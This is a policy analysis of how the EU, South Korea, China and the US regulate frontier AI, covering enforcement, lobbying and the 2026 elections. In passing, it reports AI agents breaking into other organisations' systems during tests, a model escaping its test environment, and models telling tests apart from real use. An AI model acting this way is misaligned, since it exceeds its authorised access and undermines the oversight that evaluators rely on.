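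The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. A fine that large should make a large developer take the rules seriously, whereas the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53 probably wouldn't.

This arrangement is closer to the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act than to a licence, and it shares their weakness. Officials may discover that a model is dangerous only after people have used it to do harm, and a recall cannot undo the publication of its weights.

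Another difficulty is that the act may not cover accidents during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the act excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. The Commission can reasonably argue that it sometimes does, because Article 55 requires developers to address risks that stem from a model's development. That argument is much weaker for a model that its developer never releases.

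### How the rules got into the act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It covered applications, such as software for screening job candidates, but had no special rules for the models underneath them. Bertuzzi (2026) recalls in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that policymakers decided to cover models as well after ChatGPT's success. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" to its version of the bill.

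This timing made a binding law much easier to pass. A separate bill on frontier models would have needed a new proposal from the Commission and then years of work in the Parliament and among the member states. The AI Act was already in its final negotiations, and most negotiators wanted to finish it before the European elections of June 2024, so supporters of rules for models only had to win the argument over one chapter.

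The EU's AI Act nearly lost its binding rules for foundation models in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy objected to them and talks between the governments broke down. The three countries circulated a paper proposing that developers follow codes of conduct and publish basic information about their models, with no penalties at first. They wanted the act to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself. France and Germany also wanted to protect two promising developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

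Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December that kept the binding duties and the fines, but the three governments got some of what they wanted. The stricter duties apply only to the most capable models, and companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Free and open-source models below that level are exempt from some of the paperwork. Earlier compromise texts had also provided for outside experts to test the most capable models regularly, but the final act does not require this.

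These changes can't all be credited to the three governments, since negotiators had discussed separate tiers for models before November. But their resistance probably explains why the act relies so heavily on a code that companies helped discuss. The governments failed to turn the whole chapter into self-regulation, partly because the Parliament refused to give up binding rules and nobody wanted to lose a bill after more than two years of work.

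The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Some of the act's original rules on applications will take longer. The duty to assess how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights starts only in December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

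### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the office's informal talks.

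Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reported that every company answered. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins, including how many there had been, which models had caused them and what had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, a duty to report incidents will miss some of the most worrying ones, however large the fine for not reporting.

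By early December 2026, four months after enforcement began, the Commission appears to have opened no formal investigation and imposed no fine or restriction under the model rules. That is a short time for a regulator to build a case against a large company. The AI Office is also short of staff. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

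Pressure from Washington may be another reason for caution. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. Most of the developers under the AI Office's closest supervision are American.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation that wants strict enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape how the rules were applied for years. In November several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. They also wanted the office to check companies' claims about computation and test results itself, because the strictest duties depend largely on what developers declare. Without such checks, a large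 fine would rest on the company's own account of its tests and would be hard to defend in court.

The European Union has had the statutory power to take a model off the market since August 2026 but has not used it. In June, the United States used a single letter to end public access to two models, although it has no such statute.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol. The law combined 19 bills, and 260 of the 264 members who took part in the vote supported it. It took effect on 22 January 2026.

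Much of the act promotes the industry, with support for data centres, training data and research. It also requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI and to label what it produces. Companies that offer "high-impact" systems, in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, must manage the risks and ensure human oversight.

Developers of very large models have separate safety duties. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for monitoring and handling accidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. They do not need the ministry's approval to release a model.

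The act left the compute threshold for these models to a government decree, which set it at 10²⁶ operations, the figure in Biden's 2023 order. To be covered, a model must also use the most advanced technology and pose a serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. The ministry reportedly knew of no model that met all the conditions when the law took effect, so the part of the law closest to the concerns of the 2023 studies may initially have applied to nobody.

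The penalties are mild too. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), about a fiftieth of California's maximum. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer would worry more about an order or bad publicity than about the fine.

### China's filing system

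China's rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August 2023, before the Bletchley summit. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which supervises the internet, issued them with six other government bodies. Article 17 requires a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers general chatbots. The company applies through the administration's provincial office, and officials examine the material and test the model before the service can join the public list.

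Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of that August, after it was approved. The administration had listed 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Products that only call a listed model go through an easier registration.

A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that the assessment should test for, in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The other groups cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive uses. None of the groups deals with a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

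The standard sets numerical pass marks, which the American licensing proposals lacked. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The permitted questions include ones about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question.

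Chinese law calls this procedure a filing, but for public chatbots it works as a licence, because a company that cannot complete it cannot lawfully open its service to the public. It covers less than the licences proposed in Washington. Without filing, a company can still train a model of any size and use it internally or sell it only abroad. The rules apply to services, and do not clearly cover a developer that only publishes a model's weights.

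The system mainly serves to control content. A safety framework that a national standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in 2025 covers graver dangers, including misuse of AI for weapons and loss of control. But the framework is guidance, and developers do not have to pass its tests to launch a chatbot.

Chinese officials have reviewed hundreds of AI products before release, which weakens the argument that a government could never do so. This is weaker evidence that officials could judge catastrophic risk, because a censor can read an answer and decide whether the government would object to it, but nobody can establish in the same way that a model will stay under control after its release.

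### Common features and the influence of studies

| | European Union | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that meet two other conditions | Companies offering generative AI to the public |
| Before release | Notify the AI Office and assess the risks | Assess and reduce the risks | Pass a security assessment and complete a filing |
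| Government approval | Not needed | Not needed | Needed in practice |
| Main purpose | Preventing large-scale harm and protecting rights | Promoting the industry and building trust in AI | Controlling content |

All three governments had started regulating AI before ChatGPT made frontier models a political subject. The European bill dated from 2021, and Korean legislators had been proposing AI laws since 2020. China's filing requirement extended its 2022 register of recommendation algorithms. Each government could add rules for new models to these existing efforts, while Britain and the US Congress had no comparable bill close to passage in 2023.

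The best-known commissioned studies also came too late to have had much influence. China issued its rules in July 2023, three months before the British papers appeared. The European Parliament had proposed duties for models in June, and negotiators settled the final ones in December, while Gladstone was still writing its action plan. The interim International Scientific Report came out in May 2024, after the Parliament had approved the act. The Commission did pay for a study before it proposed the act in 2021, but that study examined the costs of regulating high-risk applications. It may have shaped the original bill, but it doesn't explain the chapter on models.

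South Korea passed its law late enough for legislators to have read all of these studies except the final version of the international report. But the law's compute threshold matches the one in an American executive order, and none of the studies recommended that figure.

The European code of practice is the most likely case of influence. Bengio led the International Scientific Report, published in final form in January 2025, and helped write the code, which the Commission endorsed seven months later. Both documents cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. He could easily have carried ideas from one to the other, but he and many other drafters had worked on these risks for years and might have written the same duties without the report.

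## How far cost, legal authority and evidence explain the choices

The European Union, South Korea and China all passed binding rules for AI, so cost does not stop governments that want such rules. It may still have deterred Britain and the United States, but "cost" can mean four different things: public spending, legislators' time, the burden on companies that must comply, or the chance that China catches up.

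| Measure | Public money | Legislative time | Burden on companies | Feared loss to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | £66 million a year in Britain, about $10 million in the United States | None | Almost none | None |
| Voluntary testing | Testers' pay and computing | None | Staff time, sometimes a short delay | Small |
| Reporting threshold | Small | None in the United States, where an existing law was enough | About 5,000 hours a year in total | Small |
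| Liability | Small, since courts already exist | A statute | Safeguards, insurance and possibly damages | Moderate |
| Licence before release | An agency, which fees could fund | A statute | Tests, paperwork and delay | Moderate |
| Ban on open weights | Small | Perhaps none, if export law is enough | Open developers could no longer publish their models | Large, because Chinese companies publish theirs |
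| Compute cap | Inspectors and chip tracking | A statute, plus a treaty to bind other countries | Developers give up larger models | Largest |

### Public money

American agencies that license risky products have far larger budgets than the safety institutes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which decides who may build and run a reactor, asked for $892 million and 2,606 staff for fiscal year 2027, $79 million less than it received for 2026, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines, had $7.07 billion to spend in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*.

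Taxpayers provide only part of this money. The law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget, apart from certain excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) put fiscal 2026 fees at about $820 million and the exclusions at just over $152 million. At the FDA, fees cover nearly 51% of the total, which the National Law Review called a historic high.

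| Body | Budget for 2026 | Share from fees | Can it refuse permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | None | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | None | No |
| NRC | $971 million | About 84% | Yes |
| FDA | $7.07 billion | Nearly 51% | Yes |

The NRC's budget is about 97 times CAISI's regular funding, and the FDA's is about 700 times. The FDA is the less useful comparison because it also supervises food, cosmetics and tobacco. Even the NRC has far more sites to inspect than an AI agency would, since the Commerce Department expected its reporting thresholds to cover no more than 15 companies.

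These sums are too small for public spending to explain much. The US government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, and the entire NRC accounts for about $14 of every $100,000. The British government spends about £1.3 trillion, and its institute accounts for about £5 of every £100,000. An American licensing agency might cost $100 million a year, the amount Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need. If 15 developers split that equally, each would pay less than $7 million, or about 0.13% of revenue for a company that brings in $5 billion.

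Fees create a different problem, because an agency may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay for it. This danger would be greater with 15 payers than with hundreds. Relying mostly on annual charges could partly remedy this, because the agency would have less financial reason to attract applicants or please them. The NRC gets about three-quarters of its fees from annual charges and the rest from particular services, such as reviewing an application.

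Congress might also underfund a regulator that both parties support. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls often won support from both parties, but Ball argues that the bureau never received enough money to enforce them properly and had to work with outdated computer systems. This is a good reason to expect an AI regulator to be weak. But the shortage did not stop the government from adopting the chip controls, so underfunding is a poor explanation for why there is no licensing law.

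### Legislators' time, companies' costs and China

Congress often takes many years to pass major regulation. In his 1998 essay on environmental law, *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, Melnick notes that nearly every Congress of the 1980s considered amending the Clean Air Act, but the amendments passed only in 1990. By that standard, three years without a federal law on frontier models is unremarkable. In Britain, the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its timetable, so a lack of time usually means that ministers preferred other bills. Lack of time also cannot explain the veto of SB 1047, because California's legislature had already passed the bill.

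The burden on companies fits the American record better. Companies had to do little for the institutes and could refuse the tests, while the most burdensome measures mostly failed. Officials may have spared companies because they thought the burden would harm the economy or because the companies objected, and the size of the burden does not show which reason mattered more.

Fear of China is most persuasive as a reason to reject limits on open weights and training. NTIA said in 2024 that restrictions on weights would work well only if other countries broadly agreed on their scope. If America acted alone, its developers could no longer publish their model weights, while Chinese companies would continue to publish theirs. A national compute cap has the same weakness and would also stop American developers from building their next models.

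The same fear of losing the lead to China is a weaker argument against requiring a licence to release a model. While waiting for permission, a developer can keep using the model internally and start training the next one. In 2026, GPT-5.6 reached the public about twelve days late. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if American development stopped. Even if the whole delay counted against that lead, it would reduce the lead by only about 7%. A slow agency with no deadline could reduce it by more.

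Concern about rivals can also lead a government to impose controls. The Commerce Department partly justified its order against Anthropic by citing the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the company's models. The order also took both models away from American users, so officials were evidently willing to accept some loss at home.

### Legal authority

A simpler explanation is that governments did what existing law allowed. The American institute needed only a decision by the Commerce Secretary, and companies agreed to its tests. President Biden used a 1950 law to order companies to report large training runs, and the Trump administration used a 2018 export law to hold back two models. A general licence, a cap on domestic training and a new federal right to sue all required new laws, and Congress passed none of them.

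This explanation fits federal policy in Washington very well, but it is incomplete. NTIA thought existing export law might allow the government to restrict open weights, but the government did not restrict them. Officials can also stretch their authority, as the Commerce Department arguably did when it treated the use of Anthropic's models over the internet as an export. The limits of legal authority therefore depend partly on how much legal risk officials are willing to take.

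The explanation also leaves open why legislators did not grant the missing authority. The European Parliament, South Korea's National Assembly and California's legislature all passed statutes on frontier models, and Britain's Parliament could do the same. The need for a statute explains why the institutes came first, but it does much less to explain why Britain still had no law on frontier models three years later.

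Measures that need no statute are also easy to undo. The Trump administration abandoned Biden's reporting order after less than 15 months and his export rule on chips and closed model weights after about four months. California's SB 53 is a statute, so it will stay in force unless the legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or federal law overrides it.

The next president may cancel measures that rest on executive power, and this risk matters more for some measures than for others. A testing agreement can be useful even if it lasts only a year, because officials learn something from each model. A reporting system becomes more valuable with time, since officials need several years of figures to see a trend. A licensing system would suffer most, because developers have little reason to reorganise their work around rules that may not last. Governments that relied on executive power therefore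 had a practical reason to choose lighter measures.

### Lack of evidence

Bengio's International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before they understand a risk may impose useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for proof, the damage may come first. The second edition, published in February 2026, says the dilemma arises because AI's capabilities grow quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes pre-release test results harder to trust.

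Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would prevent $5 billion of damage a year if a suspected danger is real. If officials put the chance of that at 10%, the rule prevents $500 million of damage a year on average, which is less than it costs. If a year of research raises their estimate to 40%, the average benefit is $2 billion a year and officials should adopt the rule. Waiting for the research is reasonable if the rule would still work a year later. But a ban on publishing a model's weights does not work once people have downloaded them, so officials may have to decide while the evidence is still poor.

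If this explanation is right, governments will start by gathering information, as the institutes do and as NTIA recommended for open weights. They will adopt strict rules first where officials can measure the harm. China's approval system for public chatbots fits, because officials can check answers for forbidden content. Compute caps address harms that are much harder to measure, and no government appears to have adopted them.

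But a lack of evidence is a reason to demand information from companies, so it does not explain the United States' choices on reporting and testing. NTIA itself wanted the government to require audits of some closed models, where appropriate and legally possible. Trump revoked the order that made companies report their training runs, and Congress has not acted on the 2025 bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would make testing compulsory. Both measures would have helped officials find out whether AI was dangerous, without requiring proof beforehand.

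The events of 2026 are also hard to explain by evidence alone. Mythos and the summer's break-ins by AI agents strengthened the case for binding rules, but the White House responded mostly with voluntary reviews and a voluntary accord. Its one strict measure, the order against Anthropic, rested on evidence that the company disputed and the government did not publish. However, members of Congress introduced several bills that summer, so the evidence may still lead to a law.

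### Who pays and who benefits

James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, argued that the politics of a measure depends on who it burdens and who it benefits. For his book *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sent students into government agencies to test economists' theories, especially the idea that industries "capture" their regulators, according to a Contemporary Thinkers web page about the book. Wilson thought those theories were misguided.

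James Q. Wilson distinguished concentrated costs and benefits, which fall on a small group, from diffuse ones, which many people share. Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* sets out the four combinations. If costs are diffuse and benefits concentrated, the result is client politics, in which a small group quietly gets what it wants. If both are concentrated, organised groups fight each other. If both are diffuse, the outcome depends on general public support. A measure with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits usually needs a political entrepreneur, someone who can rouse people who would each gain only a little.

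OpenStax's textbook chapter *Special Interest Politics* uses an example to show why measures whose costs fall on a few companies struggle. A pollution rule would cost ten companies $8 million each and give every American an average benefit of $10. The total benefit is about $3.4 billion, more than 40 times the total cost. But each company will fight hard over $8 million, while hardly anyone will call a legislator about $10.

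Under a licensing law for frontier models, a few developers would pay and the public would share the benefit of fewer accidents. Liability is similar, except that the future victims who would gain most cannot organise because they don't know who they are. Institutes are much easier to adopt because taxpayers share their small cost and the companies get expert testing. Wilson's account therefore predicts the main American pattern without assuming that governments lacked money or legal power.

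It also fits the European negotiations. Most of the developers covered by Europe's strictest duties were American, and the strongest resistance came after France and Germany began to worry about their own promising companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

Strict laws are still possible under Wilson's categories, as environmental policy shows. Melnick describes how Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, labelled votes in Congress as for or against consumers. Environmental groups copied the method and named the legislators with the worst records the "Dirty Dozen". They only had to convince legislators that voters might become angry, which did not require organising millions of people. In California, Scott Wiener did part of a policy entrepreneur's work by getting SB 1047 through both houses, but he could not make a veto politically damaging enough to deter Newsom.

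The break-in at Hugging Face gave lawmakers a vivid example of an AI system escaping control, but no federal law had followed by early December. The Niskanen Center's *Can Corporate Scandals Reinvigorate Democracy*, an interview with the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, notes that scandals often mobilise the public but have a mixed record of changing policy, especially in the United States.

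A deeper objection is that politicians help decide who pays. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on political analysis, therefore looks at whether supporters and opponents are organised instead of treating the distribution of costs as a given. SB 53 supports this objection. Legislators limited its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which concentrated the costs on a few powerful companies. On Wilson's account, this should have made the law harder to pass, but it passed, probably because those costs were low.

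The benefits of licensing might also become concentrated. Ball warns that lawyers, teachers, health-care companies and other groups threatened by AI could press a central regulator to slow the technology down or require a licensed professional to check its work. If he is right, licensing could gain organised supporters who care more about protecting themselves from competition than about preventing catastrophes, which would improve its chances in Congress but make the resulting law worse.

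### Why governments prefer soft law

In 2000, the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal offered a different explanation, based on agreements between countries. They considered a legal arrangement "harder" the more strictly it binds the parties, the more precise its rules are and the more power it gives an independent body to interpret and apply them. Soft law is weaker in one or more of these respects. States often prefer it because it is easier to agree on, leaves room to learn, takes away less of their sovereignty and lets parties with different interests compromise.

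This describes the AI summits well. Governments with very different interests agreed on non-binding declarations in time for the Bletchley and Seoul meetings. A treaty with inspectors would probably have taken years, if they had agreed on one at all. The European code of practice fits too, because companies don't have to sign it. That probably made it easier for the governments that had wanted self-regulation to accept the binding act.

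The theory is less useful inside one country. Congress can bind all American companies without their agreement and without giving up sovereignty. Abbott and Snidal also recognised that hard law makes promises more credible, which matters most when each party gains by breaking them. Frontier developers are in that position, as Anthropic's weakened promise to pause showed. On this point the theory is an argument for a statute, but Washington relied on promises.

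If soft law mainly gives governments time to learn, it should also harden as they learn more. This did not happen in the United States in 2026. The June order was strictly binding, but it was imprecise and left every decision to the department that wrote it. The government then returned to voluntary reviews, followed by an accord that was more precise but no outside body could enforce.

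## How far industry opposition explains the choices

In May 2023, two leading AI companies asked for a licensing law, although Wilson's theory predicts that AI developers will resist one because they would bear most of its cost. OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators that an American or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). Nine days later, Microsoft published *Governing AI*, which proposed a new agency to license highly capable models and the data centres that run them. The law firm Pillsbury reported that three Democratic senators and the Republican Lindsey Graham supported a federal AI agency at the hearing.

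Congress passed no licensing law, so a measure could fail even when two prominent companies had publicly requested it. By 2025 both had turned against government approval of models.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft changed their positions

Altman's written evidence was more cautious than his spoken proposal. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of capability. Under a registration requirement, a company only has to tell officials that a model exists, so he had not committed OpenAI in writing to supporting an agency that could refuse permission.

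In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked Altman how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, agreed that such requirements would slow innovation. Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said he didn't think anyone on his side of the committee was proposing European-style approval. Europe's AI Act does not require prior approval for these models either.

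Altman's two answers do not strictly contradict each other, because Cruz had asked about AI in general, while Altman's earlier proposal covered only the most capable models. But Altman could have suggested a narrower licence in 2025 and did not. He told Schatz that self-regulation was insufficient and "some policy is good", but said he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he learned "how the world works".

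Others attributed Altman's change of position to politics and business. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted that a different party was in power. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his company's interests and adapting to the mood in Washington.

OpenAI had more to lose from a delay at the time of the 2025 hearing than when it released GPT-4 in 2023. It had tested GPT-4 for over six months before releasing it, and a government review during those months might have added little delay. By the hearing, more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and Altman thought American models were only slightly ahead of China's.

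A more cynical explanation is that OpenAI wanted a licence in 2023 to keep out smaller competitors. Ball is generally sceptical of this motive, because large technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. The motive also doesn't explain why OpenAI gave up the idea as it grew larger. Changed political and commercial incentives explain the reversal more convincingly, although they don't show that Altman's original concern was insincere.

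In June 2026 OpenAI moved partway back toward its earlier position, publishing a blueprint for a federal law that would make testing by CAISI compulsory before a release. But Khan points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that CAISI could not block the model, and that the developer could release it if the tests missed a deadline. In September Altman called the voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

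Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse releases that failed the tests. This proposal was much closer to the licence Altman had described in 2023. By the summer of 2026, two of the leading laboratories disagreed about whether the government should have a veto over releases.

### Arguments against stricter rules

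Altman's main reason for opposing prior approval was competition with foreign companies. He argued that people would choose another country's products if American ones were worse, and that a developer needs computing power, algorithms and data to build the best models. But most of his explanation concerned limits on training data and obstacles to building data centres and chips, and he did not say why a short review of a few finished models would be disastrous.

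His point about timing was stronger. He feared governments would set standards too early, and wanted industry to work out suitable ones before a public body adopted them. Testers still have no agreed way to measure loss of control, so a detailed standard could easily have required the wrong precautions. But companies would also have an interest in setting standards they already met.

Google raised other objections in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to a summary by Just Security. It argued that a developer should not be responsible for every use of its model, especially when a customer controls that use and the developer can't see it. It also warned that compulsory disclosures could help attackers get around a model's safeguards. Both objections are reasonable, but neither rules out regulation. Lawmakers could hold developers responsible only for faults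 they could have prevented, and regulators could receive sensitive details in confidence.

Many companies also dislike following different rules in each state. This is a serious problem for a small company that sells an AI product nationally and has few lawyers. The frontier safety laws in California and New York create less of a problem for such companies because the laws' main duties apply only to large developers. In its blueprint, OpenAI described the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing common requirements, which weakens the complaint that they conflict.

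### Different companies, different interests

Developers that publish their model weights have a particular reason to oppose duties that continue after release, because they no longer control the copies. A rule that sounds neutral can therefore burden OpenAI and an open-model developer very differently. This helps explain why open developers objected to SB 1047's shutdown rule and sought exemptions from Europe's AI Act.

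Investors often own shares in many AI companies, including start-ups that build products on other companies' models. They benefit if the whole industry grows quickly, so a rule that helped one large laboratory could still reduce the value of their other investments. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy".

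Limits on hardware would hurt chip makers most directly. At the 2025 hearing Lisa Su, head of the chip company AMD, agreed with Altman about prior approval, but she also asked for wide foreign access to American technology. She warned that other countries' products would fill the gap if American companies could not sell theirs. Licensing model releases might barely affect AMD, but a compute cap could reduce demand for its best products.

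Anthropic's interests differ again. In its comments on the Action Plan, it asked the government to do more to stop the smuggling of advanced chips into China. This would mainly hurt Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic, but it could also reduce chip makers' sales.

### Lobbyists and requests to the White House

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, by which time industry had hired 85% of them. The figures show unequal access to politicians, but not what the lobbyists asked for or whether they got it.

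The comments that companies sent to the White House in March 2025 on the Action Plan are more useful because they contain specific requests. Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, wanted federal law to override state AI laws. OpenAI no longer asked for licences and instead proposed a voluntary partnership overseen by the Commerce Department. The partnership would give AI companies a single "front door" to the federal government and might be created by "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute.

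Three months later the Commerce Secretary renamed the institute and made it industry's main point of contact for testing. This closely matched OpenAI's request, and the company may have influenced the decision. But Anthropic and several other organisations had also asked the administration to keep the institute, and officials might have chosen the same arrangement without these requests.

The companies also wanted the Biden administration's export rule changed. Google said the rule should not place disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The industry again got what it wanted, but Cruz and the committee's leading Democrat, Maria Cantwell, had also opposed the rule.

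### The interview study of regulatory capture

Wei and colleagues studied how companies influence AI policy in the United States. They defined regulatory capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest, so successful lobbying alone would not count. Capture can produce strict rules that keep out competitors, weak rules, or no rules at all.

The researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. Thirteen were Americans or people working on American policy, and the other four were experts from European or British organisations. The researchers excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of possible methods of influence and asked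 which mattered most.

| Method of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by presenting regulation as a threat to the race with China | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise influencing academic research | 10 |
| Controlling information about models | 9 |
| Using the status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
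| Influencing the media | 7 |

Most interviewees worried about weak or absent regulation. Only three discussed companies using AI rules to hold back competitors, and one of them thought this made little sense when a training run could cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staff member suggested that large companies might want the law to require their existing practices, so that competitors would have to bear the same costs.

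The finding about agenda-setting fits what happened later. Some experts worried that companies' voluntary safety policies would become the model for legislation, and California and New York did pass laws based on published safety plans. Companies may have influenced those laws even without lobbying for particular clauses, although legislators might also copy a company's practice because it works.

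Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy by early 2024. The sample was small, and the researchers found interviewees partly through their own contacts. The figures count how many interviews mentioned a method of influence and don't measure how much that method changed policy. Interviews with company lobbyists might have given a different picture, though lobbyists would have had reasons to play down their influence.

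Later writing is more pessimistic. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry's influence as a threat to the rule of law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that new regulation could increase that influence, because officials who lack expertise have to ask the companies for it. That risk is a good argument for giving testing agencies enough money to hire their own experts.

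### Election spending in 2026

Investors and AI companies also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future was the largest such network opposed to strict AI rules. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

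Leading the Future's main opponent was Public First, whose allied committee had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. AI companies and their backers therefore funded both sides. The table uses the results in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared when two of Leading the Future's races still had no declared winner.

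| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic; supporters of AI safety |
| Aim | Light federal rules that replace state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Primary involving Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

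Leading the Future chose many candidates in safe seats, which makes its 85% success rate look better against Public First's 59%. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED finding cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The best known of those who lost was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

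Leading the Future's clearest success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. He lost a Democratic primary in June even though Public First spent nearly twice as much to support him. Other legislators may have learned from his loss that writing an AI law could attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. But many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign, and Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation.

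Voters' views limited what the money could achieve. An exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reported that several successful Democrats campaigned on anger about data centres. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, also won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

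This spending can't explain why Congress did not pass a licensing law in 2023 or why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, because Leading the Future only started in August 2025. It could still influence the next Congress. Candidates the group helps elect could help block a bill without agreeing on an alternative, since most Senate legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes to proceed and 41 opponents can stop it.

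### The fight over state laws

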